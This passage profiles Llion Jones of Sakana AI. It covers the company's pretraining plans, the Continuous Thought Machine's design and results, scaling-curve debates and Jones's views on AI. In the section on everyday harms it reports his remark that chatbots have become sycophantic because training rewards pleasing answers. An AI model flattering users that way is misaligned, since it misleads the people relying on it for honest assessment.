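At the same symposium, the company announced that it would pretrain its own language models, which means training them from scratch. Takuya Akiba, its chief scientist, said the series was provisionally named Sakana Sawara and that a first, small model was due in spring 2027 if all goes well. This was a change from the Series B announcement, in which Sakana AI had presented its methods as an alternative to "training yet another large foundation model from scratch" and argued that Japan should concentrate on post-training, or adapting already pretrained models to particular uses. Ha now described pretraining as one of three pillars of Japanese independence in AI, along with post-training and the coordination of many models.

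Sakana Namazu Small, released a month later, suggests a practical reason. Sakana AI made the model, which has 30 billion parameters (weights), by further training an open model from Nvidia. It beat an Nvidia model four times its size on average across 25 tests, mainly because of its results on web searches and long documents. But on a test of factual questions in Japanese it scored 8.0, against 24.9 for the larger model and 9.2 for Nvidia's own version of the small one. A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, so a company that starts from someone else's model has limited control over that knowledge.

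Jones has no visible part in these plans. Recruits to the self-improvement lab work directly with Ha, according to Sakana AI's job advertisement. Jones was not listed as a speaker at the symposium.

The company has moved further into products and government work. It began selling Sakana Marlin, an AI research assistant for businesses, in June 2026 and released a mobile chat app on 2 December. On 27 November it founded a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to develop AI for defence and intelligence, with Ito as chief executive.

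## Research and public positions as chief technology officer

The job Jones describes involves more management than research. In his profile for the University of Birmingham, he lists managing people and projects, interviewing candidates, giving talks and going to conferences. He tells new employees to work on whatever they find interesting and important, because he wants Sakana AI to have the freedom the Transformer team had at Google.

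He doesn't expect that freedom to last by itself. In a BBC Wales interview in November 2025, republished by MyJoyOnline, he said he would try to protect it "as long as I can". He also called the company's focus on speculative research unique, which was an exaggeration. Two months later, at the DLD conference in Munich, he said that most of Sakana AI's resources go into exploiting current technology and that a dedicated part of the company works without a plan. These remarks are reported in Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), an unsigned summary of the panel.

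In September 2026 Sakana AI announced the Frontier Intelligence Group, a collective that had been growing inside the company. Its members meet regularly to discuss ideas that challenge the mainstream, invite outside researchers, and get time for long-term projects without pressure to raise benchmark scores. Much of the announcement's reasoning comes from Jones's talks. One principle, which he borrowed from the engineer Brian Cheung, is that people should only do research that wouldn't happen without them. Someone with an unusual project also has less reason to fear that another group will publish first. Another principle, "Greatness Cannot Be Planned", comes from a book by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argue that the most interesting discoveries come from exploring without a fixed goal. As an example, Sakana AI cites the botanist who discovered liquid crystals while studying substances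 in carrots.

One of the group's projects is a training method that relies on local updates, as the brain presumably does, and can train networks of up to 1,000 layers. The group also still works on improving the Transformer. A project with Nvidia makes Transformers faster and lets them use less power by activating only some of their units.

Although Jones is Sakana AI's chief technology officer, he is an author on only some of its publications. He is not an author on the paper about The AI Scientist. By his account in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), the work began when an individual researcher asked whether automated science was possible yet.

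Jones is the last of five authors on the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) paper (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025), a position that often goes to the senior researcher. His main contribution may have been allowing the work to begin. He recalled in his TED talk that an employee, probably first author Luke Darlow, came to him with the idea, and he said to work on it for a week and see what happened. The project later earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, according to VentureBeat.

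### How the Continuous Thought Machine works

In most neural networks a unit, or neuron, adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is a single number, and the timing of the neuron's activity plays no part. In the CTM, timing carries the information. The network works on an image or a maze over a series of internal time steps, called ticks, while the input itself stays the same. Each tick has five stages:

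1. A shared network, the synapse model, combines the latest outputs of all the neurons with information from the input. It produces one new signal for each neuron.
2. Each neuron stores its most recent signals. Histories of 10 to 100 ticks worked well.
3. Each neuron runs its own small network on this history to compute its next output. No other neuron shares its weights.
4. The CTM measures how closely pairs of neurons have moved together over all the ticks so far.
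5. From these measurements it computes an answer and also a query for an attention operation, which determines what the network reads from the input at the next tick.

Darlow and his co-authors call the measurement in stage 4 synchronization. In its simplest form, for neurons i and j with outputs z, it is

$$S_{ij}^{t}=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} z_i^{\tau}\,z_j^{\tau}$$

that is, multiply the two outputs at each tick and add up the products. Suppose neuron A outputs 1, −1, 1 over three ticks, neuron B does the same, and neuron C outputs −1, 1, 1. A and B have a synchronization of 3, and A and C have −1. At the third tick all three neurons output 1, so a snapshot taken then would show no difference between them. The team did start with snapshots, but the neurons tended to oscillate and the results were unstable.

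The full version adds a learned decay for each pair, so that older ticks can count for less. Only 3 of about 8,200 pairs developed a meaningful decay for photographs, compared with about 3% of pairs for mazes. A network with 1,000 neurons has 500,500 possible pairs, counting each neuron with itself, so the CTM uses a random sample of them.

The network gives an answer at every tick, with a certainty between 0 (all answers equally likely) and 1 (all the probability on one answer). Training averages the error at two ticks, the one with the lowest error and the one with the highest certainty. Training therefore doesn't push the CTM to delay its answer until the last tick, and a user can stop it once its certainty passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, most photographs needed fewer than 10 of the 50 available ticks, but about a fifth never reached that certainty.

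The CTM is a proposed successor to the Transformer, but it keeps much of the old design, including attention. It also brings back a limitation that the Transformer had removed, because each tick must finish before the next can begin. In one test on small images, a pass through the CTM took about 2.4 times as long as a pass through an LSTM recurrent network. Antoine Buteau quotes Jones acknowledging the difficulty: "Now, of course, the hardware is designed for the transformer."

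### What the tests found

| Test | CTM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 72.47% correct on the first guess, 89.89% within five guesses | None |
| Mazes | High accuracy on long routes | Best LSTM failed after about 20 steps |
| Running parity of 64 numbers, each 1 or −1 | 100% in some runs | Best LSTM 67% |
| Arithmetic on handwritten digits, 10 ticks per input | Over 96% | LSTM 21% or less |

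In the maze test, the CTM received a 39 × 39 pixel image and had to output up to 100 moves. The team gave it no information about the position of each part of the image, so it had to keep track of where it was. Its attention moved along the route and, when the CTM ran for twice as many ticks as in training, continued past the hundredth move. The team also tried longer routes by restarting the CTM from wherever its last route had ended. It solved these almost perfectly in mazes of the same size, but did worse in 99 × 99 pixel mazes.

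This is good evidence that the CTM learned a procedure rather than memorizing mazes, but weaker evidence that it is better than other designs. Darlow and colleagues acknowledge that networks that mark each pixel as on or off the route can already solve mazes far larger than the ones they trained on. The researchers ruled out that format to make the task harder. They also set up the LSTMs themselves and had trouble getting them to train at all with many ticks. In the digit test, the LSTM did better than the CTM when each input got a single tick.

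Jones likes to mention the CTM's calibration. A network is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and at the MUFG event in March 2026 he said the CTM achieved exactly this. In the published results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the CTM was better calibrated than the other networks tested and a human baseline, but it was not perfect. The team averaged its confidence over all ticks, which lowers the figure because the network is less sure early on. This averaging cannot fully explain the CTM's good calibration, since the LSTM was underconfident when measured the same way.

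These results are little evidence of how the CTM would perform on language or at larger scale. The team compared it with LSTMs and networks without recurrence, but not with Transformers, and the question-answering test consisted of sums with handwritten digits. The parity results varied a lot between training runs, and in one example the CTM failed on a sequence with no negative numbers, which should be the easiest case. The team said it wanted to share an idea and was not trying to set records. The paper succeeds at that, but it leaves open whether the CTM could replace existing models.

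### The argument against a single design

At the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025, Jones said that he was "absolutely sick" of Transformers and had decided at the start of that year to spend drastically less time on them. He argued that money had narrowed the range of AI research. Investors want returns, and anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing much the same thing, so people rush their papers and choose safe projects. He doubted that researchers hired for a million dollars a year feel free to try wild ideas. He also thought the Transformer's success made this worse, because more people would look for something better if it worked less well.

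"I'm really worried that we're kind of stuck in this local minimum now," he said in a podcast interview a month later. A local minimum is a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a better one exists further away. His example is the recurrent network, which researchers were still refining when the Transformer made most of that effort irrelevant. The example shows that a field can get stuck, but nobody knows whether there is a better design than the Transformer, so Jones went too far when he told the TED audience that the industry was "almost certainly" stuck now.

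He is more convincing on particular weaknesses. At the MUFG event he said that a 16-year-old learns to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data that a self-driving car needs, and can then drive in Paris as well as in California. The comparison leaves out the 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move, and the hundreds of millions of years over which the human brain evolved. But even a much smaller gap would matter, for instance to a bank that wants to analyse a client about whom it has little data. The CTM does not address this directly, because its tests measured accuracy rather than how many examples it needs.

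At DLD he criticised language models for reasoning by writing out text. He compared it to having to write down every thought, a book's worth, before answering a question. The CTM's ticks are meant to let a network work through a problem internally. He also cited Sudoku-Bench, his team's collection of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of rules, on which the best language models still did badly in January 2026. Sakana AI wrote in September that current systems "falter badly" in genuinely new situations. That is too sweeping, and in the same announcement the company credits these systems with insights into long-standing mathematical problems.

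Jones surprised the DLD audience by calling the Transformer "an engineering breakthrough" and not an architectural one. He said its parts already existed and recurrent networks would work just as well if they scaled as effectively. He put the speedup at a thousandfold for a thousand words, which is an upper limit because recurrent networks could already process many sentences at once. His larger point is fair but awkward for him, because if the Transformer succeeded by scaling, a cleverer design that doesn't scale will lose to it.

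### Scaling curves and falling loss

In May 2026, Jones and Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, a co-author of the Transformer paper, took part in a San Francisco debate called "Transformer vs Post-Transformer". Kaiser argued that a rival to the Transformer must show a better scaling curve, meaning that its errors fall faster as it gets more computing power and data. Jones conceded that any successor would have to scale.

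The Frontier Intelligence Group partly answers this in its announcement, arguing that a new design may at first perform worse and that neural networks themselves took decades to overtake other methods. This is true, but it doesn't exempt a new design from Kaiser's test. A design can start behind and still improve faster, and researchers can begin to check this by training small models of several sizes. The closest the CTM paper comes to such a check is a test on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs, and the result was not encouraging. Accuracy rose with the number of neurons up to a point and then fell, perhaps because the larger networks needed more training than the fixed amount they received.

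Meanwhile, progress with the standard approach has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its models' perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if four tokens were equally likely to come next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after.

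This counts against the idea, raised in VentureBeat's report on the TED talk, that the returns from building larger models were running out. It doesn't refute Jones, who said that a better design might progress faster, not that progress would stop. A chart of OpenAI's models can't settle his claim. Perplexity also doesn't show how much data a model needed to reach a given score. The measurements cover only 13 models and one set of text from OpenAI's own code, and they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

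On the forum LessWrong, a user called gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration came from OpenAI falling behind on pretraining for two years and then applying two years of research at once. If so, part of the jump is catching up, and the steep rate may not last. This is a guess based on public remarks, but a plausible one.

An experiment from before OpenAI's release is more directly relevant to the role of design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and public data from different years. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models and training methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Jones could take the smaller figure as a sign that tinkering with one design yields little. Kaiser could reply that design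 isn't the source of most of the gains. Because the models were small, neither reading can be safely applied to the largest systems.

### Views on AI's effects

Jones wants to replace the Transformer but remains enthusiastic about it. "I haven't suddenly become anti-Transformer," he told the MUFG audience, and he cited coding agents as an area of major advances. He had once given up on writing his own machine learning framework because it was too complex. A year later he had a usable prototype within weeks, with Anthropic's Claude writing more than 95% of the code. When he thought of a better structure, he rebuilt it over a long weekend. He expects many tasks to need very little human intervention by about 2029.

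He also said there that AI is less like a bubble than a balloon, a bit too big at the moment but hard to pop. His hosts had reason to welcome this, because MUIP is the investment arm of MUFG, one of the Japanese banking groups that had put money into Sakana AI. Jones also has a start-up to fund. Other platforms where he spoke had commercial ties too. A UBS wealth manager moderated the DLD panel, and Machine Learning Street Talk's *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025), the podcast episode with Jones and Darlow, carried advertising from Google, which invested in Sakana AI two months later. These ties don't in themselves make his criticism of Transformers suspect, but the criticism also promotes a company that promises to find what comes next.

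Jones thinks that AGI in the literal sense, a system that can attempt any task, arguably arrived with large language models. He said people usually use the term to mean an AI more intelligent than any human at every task. MUIP reports that he can "imagine" predictions such as those of Ray Kurzweil, his former boss at Google, coming true, which is weaker than forecasting that they will. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity, a point of runaway technological change, by 2045. Jones's view is compatible with his criticism of scaling, since he mostly argues that a breakthrough would get there more efficiently.

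One of his supporting figures is wrong. He said that the computing power used to train AI has doubled every six months since the 1970s and 80s, and that ten more years of this would multiply it by about a million. He multiplied correctly, but computing power can't have grown that fast for that long. The large Transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Doubling every six months from 1980 to 2017 would multiply computing power by about 2 × 10²², so training a network in 1980 would have taken less than one operation.

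Jones mostly talks about the everyday harms of AI. He told BBC Wales that chatbots have become "very sycophantic", because training rewards answers that please people and people love hearing that they are right. He wants AIs to disagree with users and correct them. At the MUFG event he complained that AI-generated papers now reach every AI conference and that bored reviewers have AI read them. The AI Scientist presumably contributed to this problem. Jones does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it.

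Jones advises Britain, and Wales in particular, to stay out of the race to build the largest models, "because you're not going to win". He would rather companies and universities there get the resources and freedom to do unusual research, which he called a longer bet that could put the country "back in the race". He gave Europe the same advice at DLD. The advice is sensible for a country without giant technology companies, though it leaves open who would pay for years of research that may lead nowhere. Sakana AI was founded on the same strategy, although its pretraining plan takes it a small way into the race to build large models.
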